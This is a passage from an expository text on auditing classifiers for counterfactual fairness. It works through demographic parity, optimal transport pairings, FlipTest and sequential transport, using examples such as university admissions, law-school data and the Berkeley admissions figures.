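| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |

The first row describes the university's plain cutoff, which reaches the lower bound under the original equation and the upper bound if the noise changes sign in group 1. Exogeneity allows both cases, so narrowing the bounds requires a further assumption.

The largest possible share of reversed decisions can be small and still include everyone a selective employer accepted. If the employer accepts 5% of each group, that maximum is 10%. At 10%, everyone it accepted would have been rejected in the other group, and an equal number of rejected applicants would have been accepted. An auditor should therefore also give the bounds as a share of the people accepted.

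The share reversed can be calculated exactly, rather than only bounded, if we assume that everyone the model would accept in group 0 would also be accepted in group 1. Then q equals p0 and the share is p1 − p0. If the acceptance rates are also equal, the share is zero and the predictor is counterfactually fair. Equal acceptance rates can therefore establish counterfactual fairness, but only with an assumption about individuals that the group rates don't support by themselves.

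These bounds are unnecessary in name-swapping audits, because the auditor sees the decision on each résumé under both names. An auditor can't observe both decisions for a change that would come before someone's schooling.

### Equal acceptance rates and a hidden correlation

Silva constructs a case in which the attribute A is exogenous and parity holds, but counterfactual fairness depends on a correlation that nobody can measure. Every person has two potential scores, X(0) in group 0 and X(1) in group 1. In a simplified version, the two scores are jointly normal with correlation r, each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and both are independent of A. The file contains only the score for each person's actual group.

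Suppose a model accepts everyone with a score above 0. It accepts half of each group whatever the value of r, so parity always holds. But the people it would accept if everyone were in group 0 may differ from those it would accept if everyone were in group 1.

To find the share of reversed decisions, write

X(1) = rX(0) + √(1 − r²)Z,

where Z is another standard normal variable, independent of X(0). Plot each person as a point with coordinates X(0) and Z. The cloud of points is equally dense in every direction from the centre, so the share of people inside any wedge with its tip at the centre is the wedge's angle divided by 2π. The condition X(0) > 0 picks out one side of a line through the centre, and X(1) > 0 picks out one side of another. The angle between these lines is arccos(r). The two decisions differ in two opposite wedges, each with this angle, so

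share reversed = 2 arccos(r) / 2π = arccos(r)/π.

| Correlation r | Share of decisions reversed |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.5 | one third |
| 0 | one half |
| −1 | all |

As r varies, the share takes every value that the general bounds allow when both acceptance rates are one half.

Silva's own version has no cutoff. The predictor is the number of standard deviations a person is above or below their group's average, which here equals the score. If someone in group 0 has a score of x, their score in group 1 would be normally distributed with mean rx and variance 1 − r². If r = 0.5 and an applicant has a score of 1, their score in the other group would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. With the cutoff at 0, this applicant is accepted but would have a 28% chance of rejection in the other group.

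An experiment couldn't reveal r either, because researchers would still see only one of each person's two scores.

Many causal models assume how an applicant's potential scores in the two groups are related. The university's equation, X = 60 + 8A + U, gives each applicant the same noise in both groups, so the two potential scores have a correlation of 1. Under this equation, the weighted sum of X and A that is independent of A is X − 8A, which is counterfactually fair. Silva points out that this result depends on the equation as well as on parity, because the same formula would be unfair if each applicant had separate noise terms for the two groups. An auditor can argue that talent and health help a person in either group and that the correlation, r, should therefore be high. But even at a correlation of 0.9, about one decision in seven would be reversed if the applicant's group were changed.

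### The claim that the two criteria are basically equivalent

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that researchers have celebrated counterfactual fairness and dismissed demographic parity as crude, although the two differ little. In their Theorem 5, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. The theorem relies on a condition they state separately, that the noise, U, is independent of the protected attribute. They defend this condition partly on moral grounds. They interpret U as what people can control and deserve credit for, and they think it would be problematic if this depended on race or gender. But U can also include circumstances such as neighbourhood, which may differ between groups and have nothing to do with merit.

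Their Theorem 4, the disputed one, goes in the other direction. It states that any predictor satisfying demographic parity can be modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. The proof treats the existing prediction as an estimate, u, of the person's noise. Because the original predictor satisfies parity, u is independent of the attribute, as noise should be. The modified predictor outputs u whatever group it is given, so changing the group does not change the prediction.

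In the university example, this argument would make a plainly unfair rule count as fair. The earlier rule, which admits only scores of 70 in group 0 and 58 in group 1, satisfies parity, but changing applicants' group would reverse the decision for two thirds of them. Following Theorem 4, we set u to 1 for everyone admitted and 0 for everyone else, and treat it as a fixed trait of the applicant. The rule now looks fair because an applicant with a u of 1 is admitted whatever their group. But under the original equation, the applicant who scored 58 in group 1 would have scored 50 in group 0 and been rejected.

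Silva argues that the proof commits reification by treating a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. Calling a prediction u does not make it part of the process that produced the person's features or reveal what those features would have been in another group. Silva contrasts this with the advice of Kusner and colleagues to choose hidden causes based on explicit knowledge of the subject.

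Rosenblatt and Witter anticipate part of this objection. They cite a 2022 paper by Nilforoshan and colleagues, which shows that a predictor satisfying parity can violate counterfactual fairness under a specified causal model. They explain that their own theorem is for an analyst who has only the predictor and may build any causal model. On that reading the theorem is correct, but it is of little use to an auditor, who has to find out how the applicants' features actually arose. Silva notes that an adversary can use the same freedom against a given predictor that satisfies parity, by choosing a causal model that explains the data and makes the predictor unfair.

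Silva agrees with Rosenblatt and Witter on more than their paper's title suggests. He accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity when the predictor uses only noise that is independent of the attribute. But he objects to treating this special case as counterfactual fairness in general, because the definition also allows predictors to use causes of the attribute, and some variants exempt certain routes of influence. Predictors that use those causes or satisfy those variants don't have to produce equal group outcomes.

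### Six algorithms on the law-school data

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six ways of predicting first-year law grades. Three were their versions of the methods in the original counterfactual fairness paper. Level 1 leaves out race and sex, Level 2 infers each student's hidden knowledge from a causal model, and Level 3 uses the parts of the grades and exam scores that race and sex do not predict. Two simple methods, Listing 1 and Listing 2, adjust predictions to achieve parity. Listing 1 measures how many standard deviations a student's prediction is above or below their group's average, then converts this to the scale of the whole population. Listing 2 finds the rank of a student's prediction within their group, then replaces it with the prediction at the same rank in the whole population. The sixth is an ordinary regression on every variable.

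The parity test divided students into four groups by race and sex and checked whether predictions tended to rank higher in some groups than in others. A small p-value means the groups differ by more than chance would explain.

| Method | Typical error | p-value for equal predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.881 | 3 × 10^−179 |
| Level 1 | 0.933 | 1 × 10^−47 |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.951 |
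| Level 3 | 0.908 | 6 × 10^−15 |
| Listing 1 | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Listing 2 | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The high p-values mean only that the test found no difference, and it can miss groups that differ in spread but not in typical rank. Rosenblatt and Witter report that the two simple methods beat the other three on fairness, accuracy and efficiency. Their figures support this for Levels 1 and 2, but Level 3 had a lower error than either simple method. Kusner and colleagues found the model without race and sex more accurate than the one based on residuals, whereas Rosenblatt and Witter found the reverse, so small differences in error may depend on how researchers implement each method.

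Level 3 is the most informative row for an auditor. Rosenblatt and Witter describe it as counterfactually fair because it ignores race and sex once it has computed the residuals. Yet it clearly fails the parity test, and so do the residuals, with p-values of 0.013 for college grades and 3 × 10^−18 for exam scores. If the exogenous model behind the method were correct, the residuals would have the same distribution in every group. The failed test is therefore evidence against the model on which the case for Level 3's fairness depends. Silva similarly objects that Rosenblatt and Witter, in their experiments, confuse the definition of counterfactual fairness with its application to causal models that may be wrong. He also objects to their Level 1, because in the original paper that level uses only features that the attribute does not affect.

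The methods also disagree about individuals. Among 40 randomly chosen Black male students, the two simple methods ranked them in the same order as the ordinary regression, while Levels 1, 2 and 3 each produced a very different order. Rosenblatt and Witter think a fair algorithm should preserve the order within each group, and they ask how Level 2 and the simple methods can all be fair by the same definitions but disagree so much. They can because parity constrains only the distribution of predictions in a group, not which member gets which prediction. The disagreement is therefore evidence against their claim of equivalence.

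Silva sees no reason to preserve the order given by an unfair regression. He applied Listing 2 separately to students' true first-year grades and to the regression's predictions of them. Within small samples of Black students, the two resulting orders were only weakly related. A method can therefore preserve the regression's order perfectly and still rank students very differently from their true grades.

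### Redrawing a person's noise

Another way to turn counterfactual fairness into a group criterion is to change how the auditor treats the noise. Suppose that, instead of the noise inferred from a person's features, the auditor keeps only Z, a set of features that the attribute does not affect, such as year of birth. They then draw new noise at random from people with the same Z. If they do this for both the actual group and the counterfactual one, the fairness condition becomes

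P(Ŷ(a) = y | Z = z) = P(Ŷ(a') = y | Z = z).

If the attribute is exogenous among people with the same Z, the auditor can replace each side with a figure from the records:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a, Z = z) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a', Z = z).

This is conditional demographic parity, which requires equal predictions for members of different groups who share the same Z. Anyone with the file can test it, but it no longer compares a person with a counterfactual version of that person. At the university, group 0 applicants who scored 50, 60 or 70 would all have a counterfactual score of 58, 68 or 78 with equal chance. In the example with correlated scores, redrawing the noise pairs people as if r were 0. De Lara and colleagues describe this pairing as mathematically valid but hard to justify, because it removes any connection between people and their counterparts.

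The auditor also has to redraw the noise for both groups. If they keep the applicant's actual decision and redraw the noise only for the other group, the cutoff on X − 8A appears unfair. For example, a rejected applicant with a U of 0 would have no chance of admission in their own group, because that decision is kept, but a one-in-three chance in the other group, where the noise is redrawn.

A random decision can be counterfactually fair. Suppose the university admits a third of applicants by lottery. The lottery is counterfactually fair because each applicant would have the same chance in either group. If each applicant's result were drawn separately for each group, 4/9 of applicants would, by luck, be admitted as a member of one group and rejected as a member of the other. This lottery would fail a stricter definition that Kusner and colleagues considered, which requires the actual and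 counterfactual predictions to be equal with probability 1. They kept the original definition, partly because they doubted that independent randomness is unfair. The two definitions agree for a model that computes its prediction from the file without randomness, because the actual prediction is a single value and the counterfactual prediction has to match it.

Unlike a lottery draw, U represents facts about the applicant, namely their talent and history. An auditor who redraws U therefore discards what counterfactual fairness holds fixed. A developer who calls a model counterfactually fair on this basis has shown only conditional parity.

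### Causal graphs that call for a different group criterion

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Georgia death penalty case, the US Supreme Court found that a racial disparity was not enough to prove discrimination. Anthis and Veitch (2023) cite this ruling in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* and ask when a group comparison can test for counterfactual fairness. They find that the right comparison depends on how the data were generated. Besides demographic parity, they consider equalized odds, which requires equal rates of positive predictions among people with the same true outcome, and calibration, which requires equal outcomes among people with the same prediction.

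They give one example for each criterion:

- **Measurement error and demographic parity.** Race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one. The features that race doesn't affect have the same distribution in every group, so a fair predictor gives every group the same predictions.
- **Selection on the outcome and equalized odds.** A medical dataset includes only patients who had laboratory tests, and both illness and social status affect who gets tested. Illness may then be more common among the tested patients of one status, so a fair predictor will flag more of them. Among patients who are ill, it flags the same share of each status.
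- **Selection on the features and calibration.** A bank has data only on its own customers, and both people's finances and their group affect who becomes a customer. The customers' finances then differ between groups, and so do a fair predictor's scores. Customers with the same score still repay at the same rate.

To check these results, Anthis and Veitch added a simulated attribute to the Adult income data, introduced each kind of bias in turn, and trained a predictor designed to be counterfactually fair. They then measured how far the predictor was from satisfying each criterion.

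| Bias in the data | Gap in demographic parity | Gap in equalized odds | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, the predictor nearly satisfied the criterion the theory calls for and failed the other two. With either kind of selection, the fair predictor had a parity gap of 13 or 14 percentage points, so an auditor using a parity test on those data would have judged it unfair.

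Anthis and Veitch also make the stronger claim that in each setting, a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies the matching criterion. They assume that the attribute and the outcome do not affect each other, and that within a group, the only useful information about the outcome comes from features that the attribute does not affect. They also assume faithfulness, which rules out effects that exactly cancel. Silva's example violates faithfulness, because group membership changes individual scores but these changes cancel out across the group, so it is not a counterexample to their theorem.

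Faithfulness is least plausible for models trained to satisfy a group criterion, because the training can bring a predictor's overall association with the attribute to zero by offsetting one influence with another. Silva describes the search for a parity-satisfying combination of X and A in these terms. Anthis and Veitch nevertheless suggest using group fairness tools to enforce counterfactual fairness. Counterfactual fairness still implies the matching criterion, so a failed test is informative if the causal graph is right, but a pass is weak evidence of counterfactual fairness if the developer trained the model to pass.

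### What the Berkeley figures can reveal

When part of the attribute's influence is acceptable, a parity test also fails to isolate the effect an auditor cares about. In the autumn of 1973, Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* confirms that, in the usual causal model, the definition by Kusner and colleagues implies parity. Under that model, the gap shows that the admissions were not counterfactually fair. But the gap may exist because women applied to more selective departments. An auditor who considers that acceptable needs to know whether sex affected decisions within departments.

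The paper compares four ways to define the absence of such an effect:

- The causal graph has no arrow from sex to the decision.
- For each applicant and department, changing the applicant's sex would leave the decision the same.
- If applicants were assigned a sex and a department, sex would not affect a department's admission rate.
- In the records, each department admits men and women at equal rates.

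If no hidden factor affects more than one of the variables, the graphical and individual definitions are equivalent, and both are stricter than the two definitions based on rates. For example, changing applicants' group could reverse a department's decisions for equal numbers of them in each direction, leaving its admission rates equal. Yet the paper proves that all four definitions are compatible with exactly the same observed data. An auditor can therefore only compare admission rates within departments, and equal rates don't show whether the department treats each applicant fairly.

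Even that comparison can mislead if a hidden factor affects both the choice of department and the decision. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection to the original 1975 analysis by Peter Bickel and colleagues. For instance, if better-prepared applicants choose different departments, the men and women who apply to the same department may differ in preparation.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* allows for such a cause and uses a test based on inequalities that Judea Pearl published in 1995. Suppose sex is independent of the hidden cause and has no direct effect on decisions. Each applicant would then get the same decision from a given department d whether they were a man or a woman. The share of men who apply to d and get in can't exceed the share of all applicants whom d would admit. The share of women who apply to d and are rejected can't exceed the share whom d would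 reject. Those two limits add up to 1, so

P(D = d, admitted | man) + P(D = d, rejected | woman) ≤ 1,

where D is the applicant's department. The same holds with "man" and "woman" exchanged. The paper proves that, with two sexes and two possible decisions, data that satisfy all these inequalities are always compatible with no direct effect.

A violation would be strong evidence of discrimination, but a large university is unlikely to produce one. Suppose 30% of men and 20% of women apply to a department that admits every man and rejects every woman. The sum is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the department passes. In principle, a hidden cause could have influenced who applied, so that the department would have admitted the same men had they been women and rejected the same women had they been men.

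## Matching each person to a counterpart in another group

To tell the rejected applicant what would have happened in group 1, the auditor needs a pairing, a rule that assigns each member of one group a counterpart in the other. Exogeneity justifies using the actual members of group 1 as counterparts, but it doesn't determine which of the six one-to-one pairings of the university's scores to use. With ten people in each group, there would be more than 3.6 million possible pairings.

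De Lara and colleagues set three conditions for a valid pairing. As a group, the counterparts must have the same distribution of features as the real members of the other group. A person whose group doesn't change is their own counterpart. And the pairing must be mutual, so if Vincent is Clara's counterpart, Clara is Vincent's. A pairing may be random, which gives a person several possible counterparts with different probabilities.

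They also prove that a model that predicts without randomness is counterfactually fair exactly when it gives the same prediction to both members of every pair in the true causal pairing. An auditor who had that pairing would only need to compare predictions. Without the causal equations, the auditor has to choose a pairing, and researchers most often use optimal transport to do this.

### Optimal transport on a few data points

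Optimal transport pairs points so that the total distance between paired points, usually measured as squared distance, is as small as possible. The name comes from the problem of moving a pile of sand into a new shape with the least effort. For the university's scores, the auditor lists the possible pairings and, for each one, adds up the squared differences within pairs.

| Counterparts of 50, 60 and 70 | Sum of squared differences |
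|---|---|
| 58, 68, 78 | 64 + 64 + 64 = 192 |
| 58, 78, 68 | 64 + 324 + 4 = 392 |
| 68, 58, 78 | 324 + 4 + 64 = 392 |
| 68, 78, 58 | 324 + 324 + 144 = 792 |
| 78, 58, 68 | 784 + 4 + 4 = 792 |
| 78, 68, 58 | 784 + 64 + 144 = 992 |

The first pairing has the lowest total, so the applicant who scored 60 gets a counterpart who scored 68. This pairing keeps everyone's rank, as the pairing with the lowest total always does when there is a single feature. Suppose two people score a and b, with b above a, and their counterparts score c and d, with d above c. Matching the higher scorer with the higher counterpart makes the total smaller than the reverse by 2(b − a)(d − c), which is always positive. Any pairing that reverses two people's order therefore has a lower total after they swap counterparts.

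If the groups differ in size, the auditor has to divide people between counterparts. Suppose group 0 has two members, with scores of 50 and 70, and group 1 still has three, with scores of 58, 68 and 78. The auditor matches the person who scored 50 to the one who scored 58 with probability 2/3 and to the one who scored 68 with probability 1/3. The person who scored 70 is matched to the one who scored 78 with probability 2/3 and to the one who scored 68 with probability 1/3.

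With two or more features, the result also depends on their units. Suppose Ana and Ben are in group 0, Carl and Dana are in group 1, and the file contains a test score and a school grade for each person.

| Person | Group | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 56 | 3.0 |
| Ben | 0 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Carl | 1 | 64 | 2.2 |
| Dana | 1 | 68 | 3.2 |

In these units, pairing Ana with Carl and Ben with Dana has a cost of about 130, while pairing Ana with Dana and Ben with Carl has a cost of about 160. If the auditor multiplies grades by 10 so that they matter about as much as scores, the costs become 336 and 168, so Ana's counterpart changes from Carl to Dana. With the cutoff of 65, the university rejects Ana and Carl but admits Dana. The choice of units therefore determines whether the audit shows that Ana was rejected because of her group.

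### The FlipTest procedure

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, turned optimal transport into an audit that requires only the ability to run the model. To compare women with men, the auditor follows four steps:

1. Pair each woman with a male counterpart by optimal transport.
2. Run the model on both members of each pair.
3. Count the women whom the model rejects while accepting their counterparts, and the women whom it accepts while rejecting their counterparts.
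4. Compare the women in each set with women in general and with their own counterparts, to see who is affected and which features differ most.

If the groups are the same size and the pairing is exact, the difference between the two counts equals the difference between the numbers of women and men accepted, because pairs in which both are accepted cancel out. The counts are therefore equal exactly when demographic parity holds, but they also show how many decisions are reversed in each direction. For example, the earlier rule admits only scores of 70 in group 0 and 58 in group 1. Optimal transport pairs 50 with 58 and 70 with 78, so one decision in three is reversed in each direction, even though a parity test would show no difference.

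Black and colleagues tried FlipTest on a simulated hiring model that used work experience and hair length. The model's training method was designed to equalise hiring rates, and it hired 30% of 10,000 women and 27% of 10,000 men. FlipTest found 715 women who were rejected while their male counterparts were hired, and 1,215 women who were hired while their male counterparts were rejected. The disadvantaged women tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. The advantaged women had hair 1.6 standard deviations longer than that of their counterparts. The model used hair length as a stand-in for sex, which helped long-haired men and harmed short-haired women.

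These counts are approximate. An exact pairing is slow to compute for large groups, changes a lot from one sample to the next, and gives no counterpart to anyone outside the sample. Black and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to map each woman's features to those of a male counterpart. A second network learned to distinguish the results from real men's features, and a penalty discouraged large changes. The two counts differ by 500, or 5 percentage points, although the hiring rates differ by only about 3 percentage points. Mapping men to women instead gave counts of 774 and 1,075, which differ by 3 points.

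They also measured the error directly, using two simulated groups that did not differ in any feature the model used. An exact pairing of very large samples would have reversed no decisions, but the network reversed 315 of 10,000. If FlipTest reverses about 3% of decisions in an audit, those reversals may therefore all be due to this error.

### FlipTest and a causal model on the law-school data

Black and colleagues also compared FlipTest with the causal model that Kusner and colleagues had fitted to the law-school data. They trained a classifier on race, sex, entrance-exam score and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be in the top half. They then gave each black applicant a white counterpart in two ways. The causal model inferred the applicant's underlying knowledge and regenerated their marks with race changed, and FlipTest used the approximate transport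 map.

The causal model moved 811 black applicants from the bottom half to the top half, and transport moved 835. Neither method moved anyone in the other direction. Black and colleagues conclude that FlipTest can give nearly identical results without a causal model.

The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the classifier put no black students in the top half, according to an appendix to the paper, so no one could have moved down. The two totals could also match even if different people moved. The applicants who moved under transport tended to have higher marks than those who moved under the causal model, and transport raised their exam scores by an average of 1.43 standard deviations, compared with 1.88 under the causal model.

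The transport total of 835 black applicants also seems too high. In the reverse direction, 8,943 white applicants moved down, which is 61% of 14,649 if the counts refer to the applicants used to train the map. Since the classifier put every black applicant in the bottom half, about 61% of white applicants must have been in the top half. An exact pairing would have moved the same share of the 1,008 black applicants, or about 615 people.

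Black and colleagues recommend using the results to decide what to investigate next. They don't claim that a reversed decision proves discrimination. The employer may have a good reason to use the feature that differs, and a transport map is not evidence that race or sex caused the difference.

### When optimal transport gives the causal pairing

Under some causal models, the counterparts from optimal transport are the true ones. Let T be the function that turns the features of a person in group a into the features they would have had in group a'. Theorem 12 of De Lara and colleagues states that optimal transport with squared distance recovers T if

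- the sensitive attribute is exogenous,
- a person's group and features determine their noise, so that each person has a single counterpart,
- the features are continuous and have finite variance in each group, and
- T is the gradient of a convex function.

With one feature, the gradient condition means only that T never reverses people's order. With several features, it also requires symmetry: a small change in a person's first feature must affect their counterpart's second feature exactly as much as an equally small change in the person's second feature affects the counterpart's first.

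Under exogeneity, T maps the observed distribution of group a to that of group a'. By a known theorem, the optimal transport map is the only function that does this and is also the gradient of a convex function. So if T is the gradient of a convex function, it is the optimal transport map.

Linear additive models satisfy the theorem. An earlier example had the equations X₁ = 60 + 8A + U₁ for a test score and X₂ = 0.5X₁ + 2A + U₂ for a school grade. Moving someone from group 0 to group 1 adds 8 to their score and 0.5 × 8 + 2 = 6 to their grade, whatever their noise. So

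T(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + 8, x₂ + 6).

Optimal transport finds this shift because it picks the pairing with the smallest average squared distance between people and their counterparts. That average equals the squared length of the average move from person to counterpart, plus the variance of the individual moves around it. In any valid pairing, the average move is the difference between the two groups' averages, here (8, 6), so only the variance can change. The variance is zero only when everyone moves by the same amount, which makes the constant shift the best pairing. An auditor who trusted the linear model could also estimate this shift by subtracting one group's averages from the other's.

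The theorem does not apply to a model in which the attribute's effect on one feature depends on another feature. De Lara and colleagues give this example:

X₁ = U₁

X₂ = AX₁² + U₂

Moving someone from group 0 to group 1 leaves X₁ unchanged and adds X₁² to X₂, so T(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ + x₁²). The counterpart's second feature depends on x₁, but the first does not depend on x₂, so the Jacobian of T is not symmetric. T is therefore not a gradient, and optimal transport gives a different pairing.

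This error can occur with only two people in a group. Suppose group 0 has members with features (1, 4) and (3, 0). Their true counterparts are (1, 5) and (3, 9), at squared distances of 1 and 81, for a total of 82. Swapping the counterparts gives squared distances of 29 each, for a total of 58, so optimal transport, which minimizes the total, swaps them. The person with X₁ = 1 is then matched to a counterpart with X₁ = 3, although group membership has no effect on X₁. A model that accepts everyone with X₁ above 2 is counterfactually fair, but this audit would report that both decisions depend on group.

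De Lara and colleagues describe the theorem's conditions as an ideal setting and consider optimal transport a reasonable approximation outside it. They acknowledge that with several features it is hard to work out which causal models meet the conditions. The condition on T also concerns what would have happened to individuals, so an auditor cannot check it against the records. In the earlier example where the noise changes sign in group 1, optimal transport would pair people wrongly, and the auditor would have no way to tell.

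### Counterparts in real data

De Lara and colleagues compared the two kinds of pairing on the law-school data, using entrance-exam scores and college grades. The additive causal model produced the impossible grade averages above 4.0 because it shifts every black student by the same amount, even those already near the top.

The transport map was estimated from 800 students in each group. Its counterparts stay within the range of real students' marks, because the map has to reproduce the distribution of the other group. For most students, the two methods gave fairly similar counterparts. But the map gave poor matches to students with unusual marks, probably because there were few similar students to learn from. This makes individual audits least reliable for these students, who may have the most reason to ask for one.

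A second example used the heights and weights of 260 women and 247 men. Optimal transport matched Bob, a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, to a female counterpart who is 177 cm tall and weighs 59 kg. Matching height and weight separately by rank can produce combinations that are unusual among women, whereas optimal transport matches the two features together. However, the data do not show that Bob himself would be 177 cm tall if he were a woman.

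When an attribute has more than two values, the auditor needs a pairing for each pair of groups, so six racial categories require 15 pairings.

### Sequential transport

An auditor who knows which features cause which can use that knowledge. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, propose sequential transport, which handles one feature at a time in causal order. If X₁ affects X₂, the procedure for a person in group 0 is as follows:

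1. Find the person's rank on X₁ within group 0, and take the value of X₁ at the same rank in group 1.
2. Find the person's rank on X₂ among members of group 0 with a similar X₁.
3. Take the value of X₂ at that rank among members of group 1 whose X₁ is similar to the counterpart's.

This gives the right answer in the example where optimal transport failed. X₁ has the same distribution in both groups, so the person with features (1, 4) keeps X₁ = 1. Among people with X₁ = 1, the distribution of X₂ is shifted up by 1 in group 1, so keeping the person's rank gives X₂ = 5. Their counterpart is (1, 5), as the equations require.

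The method relies on the causal graph. Fernandes Machado and colleagues simulated a person in group 0 with a predicted score of 18.2%. If X₁ causes X₂, the person's counterpart in group 1 has a score of 61.4%. If X₂ causes X₁, the counterpart's score is 56.3%, close to the 56.5% from optimal transport. With a cutoff of 60%, the person would be rejected, and the audit would find the rejection unfair only if X₁ causes X₂.

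In another simulation, the choice of graph made little difference. Two unrelated features were spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group 0 and between 1 and 2 in group 1. The model's predicted score was

1 / (1 + e^−((X₁ + X₂)/2 + A)).

The researchers took a person in group 0 with a value of 0.5 on both features and compared three ways of changing their group.

| Version of the person | Predicted score |
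|---|---|
| Actual person in group 0 | 62.2% |
| Only the attribute changed | 81.8% |
| Counterpart from optimal transport | 90.4% |
| Counterpart from sequential transport | 92.5% |

Changing only the attribute leaves both features at 0.5, a value that nobody in group 1 has. The other two figures are higher because the counterparts also have group 1's higher features. A person at the midpoint of both ranges in group 0 would have 1.5 on both features in group 1, for a score of 92.4%. Exact optimal transport would give the same result because the groups differ by a constant shift. The gap between 90.4% and 92.5% therefore comes from estimating the pairings from only 500 simulated people, and isn't evidence of a real difference between the two methods for this person.

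### Why group averages can't test a pairing

On the law-school data, Fernandes Machado and colleagues calculated how much black students' predicted scores would rise on average if each student were replaced by their white counterpart. For a model that used race, the average rise was 0.373 with optimal transport, 0.372 with sequential transport and 0.381 with an older method based on quantile regression. For a model that did not use race, the figures were 0.182, 0.182 and 0.192.

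This agreement doesn't show that the methods choose the right counterpart for each student. In any valid pairing, even a random one, the counterparts of the black students have the same distribution of features as the white students, so their average prediction must equal the white students' average.

Disagreement is more informative because it shows that at least some counterparts do not match the other group. On the Adult income data, which include categories such as occupation, replacing women with male counterparts raised the average prediction by 0.17 with optimal transport, 0.24 with quantile regression and 0.29 with sequential transport. At most one of these can equal the actual difference between the men's and women's averages. An auditor should make this comparison before relying on any individual result.

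### Matching people on categories

Categories such as occupation or marital status have no natural order or distance, so it isn't obvious whether a female nurse's male counterpart should be a nurse, a driver or an engineer. In *Sequential Conditional Transport*, Fernandes Machado and colleagues drew the counterpart's category at random, using the probability of each category among people in the other group who share the counterpart's other features.

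*Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2025) describes a later method for categorical features. The auditor trains a classifier to predict a person's category from their other features, then replaces the category with the classifier's probabilities for each possible category. These probabilities are continuous, so the auditor can match them across groups by optimal transport, using a distance suited to proportions. To get a category back, the auditor takes the most probable one or draws one at random. The method also works within a causal graph, where the classifier uses only the causes of the category.

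In one example, a classifier predicts the purpose of loans in the German Credit data. For a woman who had borrowed for equipment, it gave probabilities of 11% for a car, 79% for equipment and 9% for something else. The method matched her with three men. Two of them, with a combined weight of 0.906, had borrowed for equipment, so her counterpart most likely did too. The example only illustrates the calculation, because sex can't be recovered from that dataset.

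In the Adult data, 62% of men and 14% of women are married, while 12% of men and 41% of women are separated. A separated woman's counterpart is therefore more likely to be a married man than a separated one. With one of the more accurate classifiers, the counterparts' average probabilities were 67% for married and 8% for separated, close to the men's actual figures of 62% and 12%.

Fernandes Machado and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated classifier will distort the results and that rare categories may need to be merged. The method also ignores the person's actual category once the classifier is trained. One of their models gave someone who had borrowed for a car a probability of 41% for a car and 42% for equipment. Two people who differ only in marital status would get the same probabilities, and so the same counterpart, even if marital status determined whether they got a loan.

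### A pairing that makes an unfair rule look fair

The freedom to choose a pairing can be abused. According to Proposition 19 of De Lara and colleagues, any classifier that satisfies demographic parity is counterfactually fair under at least one valid pairing.

If the classifier accepts the same share of both groups, the auditor can pair accepted people with accepted people and rejected people with rejected people across the two groups, in any way. Both members of every pair then get the same decision, and nobody is left over because the shares are equal.

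The earlier rule, which admits only scores of 70 in group 0 and 58 in group 1, treats two thirds of applicants unfairly under the original equation. But an auditor who pairs 70 with 58, 50 with 68 and 60 with 78 will find no unfair decisions. This pairing meets all three conditions for validity. It also implies that the applicant with the highest score in group 0 would have had the lowest score in group 1.

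De Lara and colleagues also prove that a predictor satisfies parity if it is fair under any one valid pairing. Together, the two results mean that a classifier satisfies parity exactly when it is fair under at least one valid pairing. So if a company says its model is counterfactually fair under a pairing it doesn't disclose, it has claimed only that the model satisfies parity.

De Lara and colleagues call this risk "fair-washing", and argue that practitioners must be able to justify their pairing unless legal experts have imposed one. Requiring optimal transport would rule out the pairing above, because its squared differences add up to 792 instead of 192. An auditor could still manipulate the result through the choice of features, units and distance. In the example of Ana and Dana, changing the units alone changed the result.

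### Separating what is testable from what is chosen

Causal equations combine claims about groups with claims about individuals, which makes the choice of pairing hard to see. The equation X = 60 + 8A + U describes each group's scores, but it also implies that people would keep their within-group rank if their group changed. Someone who changes the equation to express a different belief about individuals may accidentally change the group distributions too.

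In the 2025 paper that introduced the patient Alice, De Lara proposes a way to specify the two parts separately. For a single feature and two groups, it works as follows:

1. Determine the distribution of the feature in each group under intervention.
2. Give each person two standard normal values, E₀ and E₁, one for each group, and choose the correlation r between them.
3. Convert E₀ into a feature value at the same rank in group 0's distribution, and E₁ into one at the same rank in group 1's.

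Experiments can typically test the distributions in the first step, but no experiment can check the correlation r chosen in the second. Setting r to 1 keeps everyone's rank, −1 reverses the ranks, and 0 makes the two values unrelated, as in the earlier example of equal acceptance rates and a hidden correlation. Changing r does not change the group distributions.

Keeping ranks gave Alice a score of about 6.9 at the higher dose, and reversing them gave about 12.6. With a correlation of 0.61 between the two doses, her score would instead be random, with an average of about 8.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.8.

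An auditor can use the same calculation to see how much an individual result depends on the pairing. Suppose the university's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 60 in group 0 and 68 in group 1, and a standard deviation of 8 in both. Two applicants from group 0 scored 60 and 52, below the cutoff of 65. Their chances of admission in group 1 would be as follows.

| Correlation r | Applicant who scored 60 | Applicant who scored 52 |
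|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 44% |
| 0 | 65% | 65% |

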